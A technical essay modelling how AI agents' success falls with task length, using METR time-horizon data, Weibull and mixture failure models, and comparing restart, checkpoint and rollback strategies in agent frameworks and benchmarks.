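METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. For most tasks, it also pays professionals to do the same work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent makes six independent attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, the curve can be written as

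ln(p/(1 − p)) = b·ln(t₅₀/t),

where b measures how steeply success falls with length. The *50% time horizon* t₅₀ is the human task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best model at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values for later models, taken from METR's data file:

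| Model | Release | 50% horizon, with 95% interval (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 0.9 | 6.3 |
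| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 | 5.6 |

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. When it announced the task suite, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Cotra also explains that the intervals are wide because the best models now solve nearly the whole suite.

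In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

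Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the eight-hour job, a half-life 2.3 times longer would cut the expected time with restarts from 5.4 to 1.9 times the ideal time, and one 2.3 times shorter would raise it to 92 times.

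The horizons were also measured on unusually tidy tasks. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to infer METR horizons for these models from another index, but the direction agrees with METR's finding.

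### A constant failure rate per human-minute

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. The chance of success is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/t₅₀),

so the 50% horizon is a half-life. At twice that length, the agent would succeed 25% of the time. Ord's suggested explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task.

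The model also predicts the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

Ord also drew his curves over METR's plots and judged by eye that they fitted about as well overall as the logistic curves, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He called for a formal test. He also noticed that human success fell more slowly than the model predicts. People succeeded on about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours, so the model predicts 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

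The more recent models fit a constant failure rate less well than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Under Ord's formula, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. In the table above, the ratio ranges from 4.3 to 10.3, so success falls more gradually with task length than it would with a single half-life.

### A failure rate that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, so the fitted failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Most recent models had a k between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates at every task length, but k showed no clear trend.

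Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve can always fit at least as well as a constant rate, which is the special case k = 1. But k was significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced him that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He takes k = 0.6 as a typical value.

With the 50% horizon held fixed, a lower shape parameter k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. If the 50% horizon is two hours and k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks and 82% of fifteen-minute tasks, compared with 6% and 92% under a constant failure rate (k = 1). The 99% horizon is about six seconds instead of 1.7 minutes. It would reach any given length about ten doublings after the 50% horizon does, compared with about six under a constant failure rate.

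These figures for very high success rates are the least certain. The Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well: each fitted better for seven of the fourteen language models, and the logistic fitted slightly better in a combined analysis. Yet Ord reports that the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic value. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

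### Different tasks or different moments

A survival curve fitted to these data treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of an eight-hour task, though the two are different tasks. The fit also uses only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. A failure rate that falls with task length may therefore not fall during an attempt. This difference matters when fresh agents take over parts of a plan.

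Ord warned in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, as with the plans of unequal difficulty described earlier. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 45 minutes.

| Task length (human hours) | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Constant rate, half-life of two hours | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
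|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 79% | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 1 | 92% | 40% | 66% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 2% | 37% | 25% | 35% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.06% | 25% | 6% | 20% |
| 16 | 25% | 0.00004% | 12% | 0.4% | 9% |

The overall success rate is 50% at two hours, as it would be with a single two-hour half-life, but it falls much more slowly after that. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour rates has a shape parameter of 0.63, close to Ord's typical value. The apparent failure rate starts at 0.51 per hour and drops to 0.22 at two hours and 0.09 at eight, because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group.

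The same thing happens with any mixture. If the rate β varies from task to task, the apparent failure rate at length t is

r(t) = E[βe^(−βt)] / E[e^(−βt)],

which is the average of β with each task weighted by its chance of success. Differentiating shows that r(t) falls at a speed equal to the variance of β under the same weights. It therefore falls whenever the rates differ at all.

METR's logistic curve can arise in this way too. If the rates β follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/t₅₀, averaging e^(−βt) over tasks gives

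1/(1 + t/t₅₀),

which is the logistic curve with b = 1. The two horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 and 15 minutes, imply a b of 1.01. Every Weibull curve with a shape below 1 is also an average of constant-rate curves, for a suitable spread of rates. Even a perfect measurement of success at every task length could therefore not show whether the rate falls during an attempt.

Repeated attempts at the same task show that tasks of similar length differ widely in how often an agent succeeds at them. METR reports that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting from 1.5 to 3 hours and always failed on another third. If every task had the same half-life, six attempts at a task in this range would all end the same way only 3% to 7% of the time. Even with the two groups in the table, whose failure rates differ by a factor of 11, all six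 attempts would end the same way on only 36% of two-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% predicted by a logistic curve that treats attempts as independent. They also estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, although it rises steadily with length outside that range. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of 15 minutes, success would drop from 91% to 25% over that range. A Weibull curve has no such plateau either. The plateau seems to reflect which tasks METR happened to include, since a failure rate that changed with an agent's working time would be unlikely to produce one at those lengths.

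These results make a mixture of tasks very likely, and a mixture is enough to explain the fitted shapes. They do not rule out a failure rate that also falls during each attempt. Testing for this requires many attempts at the same task, with a record of when each went wrong. Suppose an hourly test shows which attempts at an eight-hour task are still on course. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of two hours, 29% of the surviving attempts would fail in each hour. With the same half-life but a rate that fell during the attempt with k = 0.6, 37% would fail in the first hour and only 12% of the survivors in the last.

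Even that result would be ambiguous, since the first hour of the task might be the hardest. If the parts of a task can be done in any order, researchers could shuffle them and compare how often agents fail on the same part when it comes early and when it comes late. If the order is fixed, they could hand the work to a fresh agent at a random point. Shuffling would work for only some of METR's tasks, because METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

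### Human hours and agent hours

All these curves measure task length in human time, but the formulas for total completion time require the agent's own working time or its cost. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. It does not publish exact times, which depend heavily on the computing provider and the software around the model.

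Converting human time to agent time is simple if the agent is faster by the same factor on every task. Suppose it works four times as fast as a human and has a half-life of two human hours. The half-life is then 30 minutes of agent time, and a task of eight human hours takes the agent two hours without failures. If failures are independent and are detected immediately, completing the task by restarting from scratch takes 10.8 agent hours on average. If they are detected only at the end of each attempt, it takes 32. These are 5.4 and 16 times the failure-free time, the same ratios as before the conversion.

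If the agent's speed advantage changes with task length, the shape of the curve changes. If the agent's working time is proportional to t^g, where t is the human time, a Weibull curve with shape k in human time has shape k/g in agent time. For example, if tasks that take a human 16 times as long take the agent only four times as long, g is one half, and a shape of 0.6 becomes 1.2. The failure rate per human hour would then fall as the task goes on, while the rate per agent hour would rise. Hamilton's finding that the failure rate falls may therefore not hold in agent time, even setting aside the mixture of tasks.

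Failed attempts also need their own measurements. An agent may finish the work and submit a wrong answer, or repeat itself until it reaches METR's limit on time or text. An attempt that reaches the limit has failed even if no single error ended it, and it may take longer than a successful one.

### Errors that agents repair themselves

METR counts an attempt as a success if the agent makes a mistake but notices it and still completes the task, so the fitted curves measure only the failures that remain after the agent has corrected what it can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes part of the growth in time horizons to agents' greater reliability and self-awareness when carrying out tasks.

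If serious errors occur at a constant rate ε and the agent independently repairs a share r of them, the remaining failure rate is

β = ε(1 − r).

An agent that makes one serious error per human hour and repairs 65% of its errors has a failure rate of 0.35 per hour, or a half-life of about two hours. Its half-life would double if it made as many errors but repaired 82.5% of them. It would also double if the agent made half as many errors and still repaired 65%, so success rates alone can't show which of the two changed.

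If agents repair the same share of their mistakes throughout a task, their failure rate stays constant, however large that share is. The good fit of a constant rate therefore need not be a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, which is how Ord interpreted it in 2025. The rate falls if agents repair a larger share as they learn more about the task.

The remaining failures are mostly errors the agent did not notice or could not fix. Saving the agent's work more often will not help with these failures unless something other than the agent's own judgement, such as an automatic test, can detect them.

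## The chance of finishing within a budget

Suppose again that failures are detected immediately. The chance of finishing a task within a budget of B working hours is P(X ≤ B), and plotting it against task length gives a reliability curve for that budget. Asmussen and colleagues mention the complement, P(X > x), as the chance that a system with time limit x has to abort a job. The examples below again use a half-life of two hours and saves that take no time.

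### Restarting until the budget runs out

A restarted task finishes within the budget if some attempt begins no later than B − t and then runs for t without failing. To find the probability, let the failures continue at the same rate after the task is done. The first attempt begins at time zero and succeeds with probability e^(−βt). Every later attempt begins at a failure. A failure falls in a very short interval ds with probability β ds, and the attempt that follows it again succeeds with probability e^(−βt). If B is at most 2t, only one failure-free run of length t can fit, so these probabilities add up without double counting:

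P(X ≤ B) = e^(−βt) + ∫ β·e^(−βt) ds = e^(−βt)(1 + β(B − t)) for t ≤ B ≤ 2t,

where the integral runs from 0 to B − t.

A single attempt at the eight-hour task succeeds 6% of the time. With a 16-hour budget, the formula gives a chance of finishing of (1 + 2.77)/16, or about 24%. The factor in brackets, here 3.8, is the average number of attempts that begin early enough to finish. The budget allows more than two attempts because most failed attempts are short. If failures were detected only at the end of each attempt, there would be time for exactly two attempts, and the chance of finishing would be 12%.

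With budgets between 2t and 3t, two full runs may fit, and the sum counts those cases twice. Subtracting

e^(−2βt)[β(B − 2t) + β²(B − 2t)²/2]

corrects this and gives 38% for the eight-hour task with a 24-hour budget. Longer budgets need more terms of the same kind, but the exponential tail is a convenient substitute. With the constant that Asmussen and colleagues derive for it, which simplifies when the failure rate is constant,

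P(X ≤ B) ≈ 1 − [(1 − γ/β)/(1 − γt)]·e^(−γB),

where γ is the decay rate γ(t) from the fixed-length case. The approximation is already within 0.1 percentage points at 16 hours.

### The same budget with hourly checkpoints

With hourly checkpoints, each one-hour segment takes 1.195 hours on average, with a variance of 0.164. The eight-hour task therefore takes 9.56 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.15 hours, so a 16-hour budget is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean.

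The one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits the chance of exceeding the mean by 5.6 standard deviations to 1/(1 + 5.6²), or about 3%. Adding up the cases by the number of failures gives the true chance, about one in 8,000, so the task finishes within the budget 99.99% of the time. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put the chance of running over at about one in 100 million, which is far too low because the time for each segment has an exponential tail.

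With a budget of twice the ideal time, a task that restarts from scratch after a failure is less likely to finish the longer it is. Its chance falls from 85% for a two-hour task to 60% at four hours, 24% at eight and 2.6% at sixteen. With hourly checkpoints, the chance rises with length, from 98% at two hours to 99.6% at four and 99.99% at eight.

### How far a budget reaches

The next table fixes the budget at 100 hours and varies the length of the task.

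| Ideal time (hours) | Finished within 100 hours, restart | Finished within 100 hours, hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | over 99.999% |
| 8 | 92% | over 99.999% |
| 10 | 68% | over 99.999% |
| 12 | 41% | over 99.999% |
| 16 | 11% | over 99.999% |
| 24 | 0.7% | over 99.999% |
| 64 | under 0.000001% | over 99.999% |
| 76 | under 0.000001% | 99% |
| 80 | under 0.000001% | 88% |
| 84 | under 0.000001% | 48% |
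| 88 | under 0.000001% | 8% |

One simple measure of a budget's reach is the task length at which the expected completion time equals the budget. Solving the two formulas for the mean gives

restart: t = ln(1 + βB)/β

checkpoints every h hours: t = B · βh/(e^(βh) − 1).

The first grows with the logarithm of the budget and the second in proportion to it.

| Budget (hours) | Reach under restart (hours) | Reach with hourly checkpoints (hours) |
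|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 10.3 | 84 |
| 200 | 12.3 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 837 |
| 10,000 | 23.5 | 8,370 |

Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 hours adds about two hours under restart, which is one half-life, and doubles the reach with checkpoints. The same is true at other success rates. The completion time of a long restarted task is nearly exponential with mean e^(βt)/β, so

P(X ≤ B) ≈ 1 − exp(−βB·e^(−βt)).

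If B doubles and t increases by one half-life, the product B·e^(−βt) stays the same. A larger budget therefore moves the restart curve to the right and hardly changes its shape. With a budget of 100 hours, the chance of finishing falls from 99% for a 6.6-hour task to 1% for a 23-hour task. With 1,000 hours, it falls from 99% for a 12.6-hour task to 1% for a 30-hour task.

The checkpoint curve stays close to 100% for most of its length and then drops steeply, which follows from the law of large numbers. A task with K segments takes an average of X/K hours per segment. This average has a mean of 1.195 hours and a standard deviation of 0.405/√K hours, so it varies less as tasks get longer. The task finishes in time if X/K is no more than B/K, the budget per segment. If the budget per segment is held fixed as K grows, the chance of finishing approaches 100% when that budget is above 1.195 hours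 and 0% when it is below.

With checkpoints and a 100-hour budget, the chance of finishing falls from 99% to 1% as the task's length increases from 76 to 91 hours, a range equal to about 18% of the 84-hour reach. With a 1,000-hour budget, the same fall occurs between about 814 and 859 hours, or 5% of the reach. The range does not narrow in this way under restart. The completion time of a long restarted task has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, however long the task is, because it depends on when a single unbroken run occurs.

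### Tasks of unequal difficulty

So far every task has had the same half-life. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 45 minutes, as in the earlier mixture that imitated a falling failure rate. If each task takes eight hours of work and the budget is 16 hours, restarting finishes 85% of the easy tasks and 0.5% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 43%, which is better than the 24% when every task has a two-hour half-life. With hourly checkpoints, the system finishes nearly all the easy tasks and about 87% of the hard ones, or about 93% overall, which is worse than the 99.99% when all tasks are equally difficult.

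The effect on repeated attempts is more striking when difficulty varies continuously. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds at a given task, and let f(p) be the density of p across tasks. If attempts at each task are independent, the share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts at each is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp.

For large n, only tasks with p of about 1/n or less are likely to remain, so the result depends on how many tasks have a success probability close to zero. Suppose that f(p) is close to c·p^(α−1) there, for some positive c and α. The same calculation as for retransmissions then gives

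share unsolved ≈ c·Γ(α)/n^α.

Differences in length are no longer necessary, because tasks of the same length can produce this power law if they differ enough in difficulty.

For example, if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts is exactly 1/(n + 1). After ten attempts, that is about 9%, compared with about 0.1% if every task had p = 0.5, the same average.

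The power law requires success probabilities that reach down to zero. If no task has p below some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that in an intermediate case, where f(p) shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c/p^a) near zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of n. If the model cannot solve some tasks at all, the unsolved share levels off at the fraction of tasks that are impossible.

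### Power laws in measured attempts

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this argument to explain why other researchers had found that average success improved as a power law in the number of attempts, even though failure on any one problem should fall exponentially when attempts are independent. They proved that a power-law density near zero is enough to produce the average pattern and that, under mild conditions, a true power law in the average implies such a density.

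Their data on mathematics came from Pythia, a family of small open language models, with 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from a benchmark called MATH. On each problem, failure fell exponentially as expected. Across all problems, the share solved after n attempts followed

−ln(share solved) ≈ a/n^b,

which is nearly the same as a power law for the unsolved share once most problems are solved. The exponent b rose from 0.194 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.370 for the largest, with 12 billion. The fitted curves imply these success rates:

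| Attempts per problem | Solved by the smallest model | Solved by the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 87% |

If the largest model had a 1.6% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve about 81% of them within 100 attempts and practically all within 10,000. With an exponent of 0.370, halving a small unsolved share takes about 6.5 times as many attempts.

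The data can't show that the power law continues indefinitely. After 10,000 failures, a problem with a one-in-a-million chance of success looks the same as an impossible one. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the measured success rates and use it to estimate how many problems have rates too close to zero to observe. On synthetic data, this method predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the success curve. But the synthetic data followed a power law by construction, so the test could not reveal a hidden group of impossible problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that benchmark designers may help create the power law by choosing problems with a wide spread of difficulty.

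Coding agents show a similar pattern. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed older runs in which an agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts at each of 266 real software issues. The agent solved 14.4% of the issues on one attempt. The unsolved share fell as a power law in the number of attempts, with an exponent of only 0.12, so doubling the attempts solved about 8% of the issues still unsolved. If the trend continued, halving the unsolved share would take more than 300 times as many attempts. Current agents solve far more of these issues on the first attempt, and their exponents may be quite different.

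Newer results on repeated attempts cover too few tries to estimate an exponent. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that a small web-browsing agent succeeded at least once in four attempts on more than 90% of tasks in three benchmarks. In *MolmoWeb* (2026), another web agent's success rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with four attempts than with one. Both figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a user benefits only if something can identify the successful attempt.

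### Dividing a budget among many tasks

When the exponent α is 1 or less, the average number of attempts per task is infinite, as it is for restarted tasks of random length. A system that works on each task until it succeeds will eventually use most of its budget on a few very hard tasks. Meir and colleagues show that when α is below 1, the number of tasks solved this way grows only as the total number of attempts raised to the power α.

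One proposed method is to try every task once, set aside the solved ones, and then try the rest again. In simulations based on recorded runs of an agent, solving 10% of the software issues took 182 attempts on average with this method and 6,448 when the agent stayed with each issue until it was solved. Solving 25% took 922 attempts instead of 16,165.

The reason is that each failure is evidence that the task is hard. If the unsolved share falls like 1/n^α, a task that has failed n times has a probability of about α/n of being solved on the next attempt. If α is 0.12, that probability is 0.24% after 50 failures, compared with 14.4% for an untried issue. Meir and colleagues prove that working in rounds is the best strategy however difficulty varies across tasks, as long as attempts are independent and nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard.

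The method has some of the advantage of the replace rule, but it only postpones hard tasks. With a finite list of tasks and enough budget, both strategies eventually solve the same ones.

### Larger budgets for a single attempt

Many evaluations of agents vary the budget for one long attempt and measure it in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on cybersecurity tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks in one AISI suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same logarithmic growth on simulated attacks of 7 and 32 steps, with no plateau.

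This is not good evidence that agents lose all their work when they fail, although it resembles the logarithmic growth expected from restarting. According to The Decoder's report on AISI's research, tasks that take human experts longer also require more tokens. If those token requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets an agent finish the same additional share of tasks, even if it never fails. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the budget with the number of tokens that a successful attempt at each task uses.

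Some tasks need more steps than a small budget allows. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 2.0% of a set of long computer tasks with a limit of 50 steps and 2.5% with a limit of 100. It completed 11.5% with a limit of 2,000 steps, using about 1,300 on average. In the model, too, the chance of finishing is zero until the budget reaches the ideal time.

A larger budget can also make results worse, which cannot happen in the model, where a finished task stays finished. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that were told to keep working whenever they tried to stop. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Some agents lost correct answers they had reached with smaller budgets, apparently because the growing history interfered with their reasoning. Using extra budget to prolong one attempt is therefore not equivalent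 to using it for new attempts.

### When the assumptions fail

If tests accept 5% of wrong results, the eight-hour task under restart has at most a 57% chance of ending with a correct result, however large the budget. Testing and saving every hour raises that maximum to 85%. Even with hourly tests and saves, the maximum falls exponentially with task length, to 27% for a 64-hour task.

The first limit is the probability that the final result is correct, which is p/(p + 0.05(1 − p)), because each attempt is correct with probability p and wrong but accepted with probability 0.05(1 − p). With checkpoints, this formula applies to each segment, and all segments must be correct. Meir and colleagues found a ceiling of this kind when they simulated a test that accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share truly solved levelled off at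 90%, compared with 99% with a perfect test.

If each save has a 1% chance of containing an error that makes all later work fail, and the system keeps only the latest save, the checkpoint curve cannot exceed 93% for an eight-hour task or 45% for an 80-hour one. The restart curve does not change, because a restarted task uses no saved state.

If every retry fails in the same place, both curves stay at the single-attempt success rate at any budget. For the eight-hour task, that rate is 6%. If only some mistakes recur, both curves level off below 100%.

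Learning from failed attempts can reduce this problem. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an agent that draws lessons from its failures and is then trained on them. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, it reached 55.8% accuracy with an average of 2.1 runs per task, matching six independent attempts without the lessons. The run count excludes reflection and training, so it overstates the saving in total budget.

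**Actions that cannot be undone.** If 5% of failures do permanent damage, the limits are 57% under restart and 85% with hourly checkpoints, the same as for tests that miss 5% of errors.

Making the attempts in a simulation first can raise these limits. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) had GPT-5.4 try a task several times against predicted responses, then used only the best-scoring attempt for real. On the AppWorld benchmark, the real success rate rose from 52% with one simulated attempt to 65% with sixteen. The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts the consequences of each action.

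## Experiments with agents that save and resume

The checkpoint formulas assume that a saved state holds everything a task needs to continue. An AI agent's state is spread across several places. Its files contain the work itself, and running processes, such as a database or a test server, hold data that may not be in any file. The conversation history contains what the agent has read, tried and decided. The agent also needs its position in the plan, including which actions have finished and which are still waiting for a reply. After a restore, the files, processes, conversation and plan all have to match one another.

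Existing systems save different parts of an agent's state. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) archives an agent's files, its transcript and the facts it has discovered, but not its running processes. *DeltaBox* (2026) copies processes as well as files. It does this while the agent waits for the language model to reply, so saving adds little time. *Agent libOS* (2026) saves messages and pending model actions, but leaves out some running tasks and the state of outside services. Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo an email or a payment, so the agent also needs a reliable record of whether it has already sent one.

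### What frameworks save and run again

Many developers build agents on a software framework that handles saving and resuming. LangGraph, which arranges an agent's steps in a graph, saves after each round of steps. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), when resuming, LangGraph reruns every step after the chosen checkpoint, including model and tool calls. CrewAI, another framework, saves by default whenever a task finishes.

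*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with simple programs in place of language models. It counted external actions separately from the frameworks' own records.

| Framework | What it saves | What ran again on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | State after each round of steps, and results of finished steps | Nothing finished after a pause for approval, but a finished step after a crash |
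| CrewAI 1.15.2 | State after finished tasks or steps | A finished step |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | The workflow's current context | The start of a step that was waiting for a human reply, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | A snapshot file | Nothing finished, but it could not resume after a crash within a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The agents' state, which the calling program must store | Nothing finished |

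In Khan's test, CrewAI ran a completed step twice, although according to its documentation, resuming does not repeat completed work. The framework's counter still showed the correct total because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values. A step that charged a customer's card would have charged it twice, and the saved state would have looked normal.

Khan also killed a two-step LangGraph program after each of its five save operations. In all four cases where the program had not yet finished, it reran completed work. The segment at risk in a completion-time calculation can therefore be longer than the gap between saves.

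### Going back, carrying on or starting again

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that saves the conversation and working files before each model call. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files to that point and adds the note.

The tasks were 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each had between 5 and 12 requirements, and a program reported to the agent the first one its submission failed to meet. A run ended when the agent met all the requirements or when five submissions in a row failed at the same one. Runs had no limit on time or steps.

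| What happens after a rejected submission | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent continues, and a safety monitor can block its actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| A new attempt starts from the original files, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent continues or returns to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

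Each strategy had three runs on every task, or 246 runs per model. With GPT-5.4, the agent that could go back succeeded in 69 runs where the continuing agent failed, and the reverse happened in only 6. Its advantage over starting again is less certain. That advantage was about 10 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 8 with GPT-5.4 mini, and the latter was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

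In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing the files. The agent that continued without restarting repaired the library but overwrote the damaged files, could not recreate them exactly, and met nine of the ten requirements. The agent that restarted from scratch recovered the files but lost its repairs, and had met eight requirements after 26 restarts. The agent that could resume from a checkpoint also overwrote the damaged files, but it went back to just before that mistake, kept its repairs, and met all ten requirements.

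Zhuang and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off. With GPT-5.4, restoring the conversation but not the files gave a success rate of 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for simply continuing. Pakhomov and colleagues likewise found that a record showing no error is worse than an accurate one if the error is still there. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%. Restoring both without the note gave 51.2%, probably because an agent with no warning tends to repeat its mistake.

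In another test, the researchers took 50 runs in which the continuing agent had failed and resumed each from two identical copies, continuing in one and going back in the other. Continuing rescued 8% of the runs and going back rescued 30%. The comparison is fair in that both copies began in the same state, but continuing had just failed repeatedly from all of these states.

The choice of tasks probably favours going back, because many involve ordinary operations that are hard to undo, such as rewriting a repository's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, going back still had the highest success rate, at 83.1%, but continuing was only about 4 points behind, at 78.7%, and starting again was now the worst, at 70.8%.

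### Whether the latest checkpoint is enough

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, compared four responses to an injected failure: stop, restart from the first step, restore the latest checkpoint, or restore the latest checkpoint that had passed its checks. In one experiment, every step before the failure passed its checks, so both checkpoint responses restored the same state. The tasks had two, four or eight steps, and each run failed once, at the last step.

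The table sets their counts beside the step formulas for a system in which every step has a 20% chance of failing.

| Steps in the task | Restart, one scripted failure | Checkpoints, one scripted failure | Restart, random failures (theory) | Checkpoints, random failures (theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 8 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 10 |

When the only failure comes at the last step, restarting doubles the work, while resuming from a checkpoint repeats only one step. Both totals therefore grow linearly with the number of steps, so the experiment could not have produced exponential growth. Restarting a 32-step task after one scripted failure would bring the total to 64 steps, whereas random failures would bring it to about 6,300 on average.

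Other experiments tested what happens when the latest checkpoint is unsuitable. In four scripted cases, the program saved an approved version and then a newer one that its rules excluded. In 20 more, GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote an approved document and left out something required, such as a heading or a citation. Restoring the latest checkpoint brought back the wrong version in all 24 cases. Every run still ended with a valid result because a later step repaired the fault.

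The latest checkpoint was therefore good enough to finish these tasks, and the success rate alone would not have revealed the bad choice. But the faults were simple, and an exact test could find them. An error that no test detects would remain in the checkpoint.

Sometimes no checkpoint is safe to resume from. Zhang and Liu also tested a program on cases in which an approval had expired or an external action might already have taken effect. It correctly refused to continue in all 24 of these runs and continued in all 12 where it should have. The researchers supplied both the facts and the rules, so the result does not show that an agent could make these judgements itself.

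### How much time one checkpoint saves

Akewar and Ranjan measured time directly, using a coding agent running GPT-5.4 on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. For each chosen point in a run, they compared a version with a checkpoint there to one without. Both versions crashed at the same later step and then recovered. This gave 53 matched pairs.

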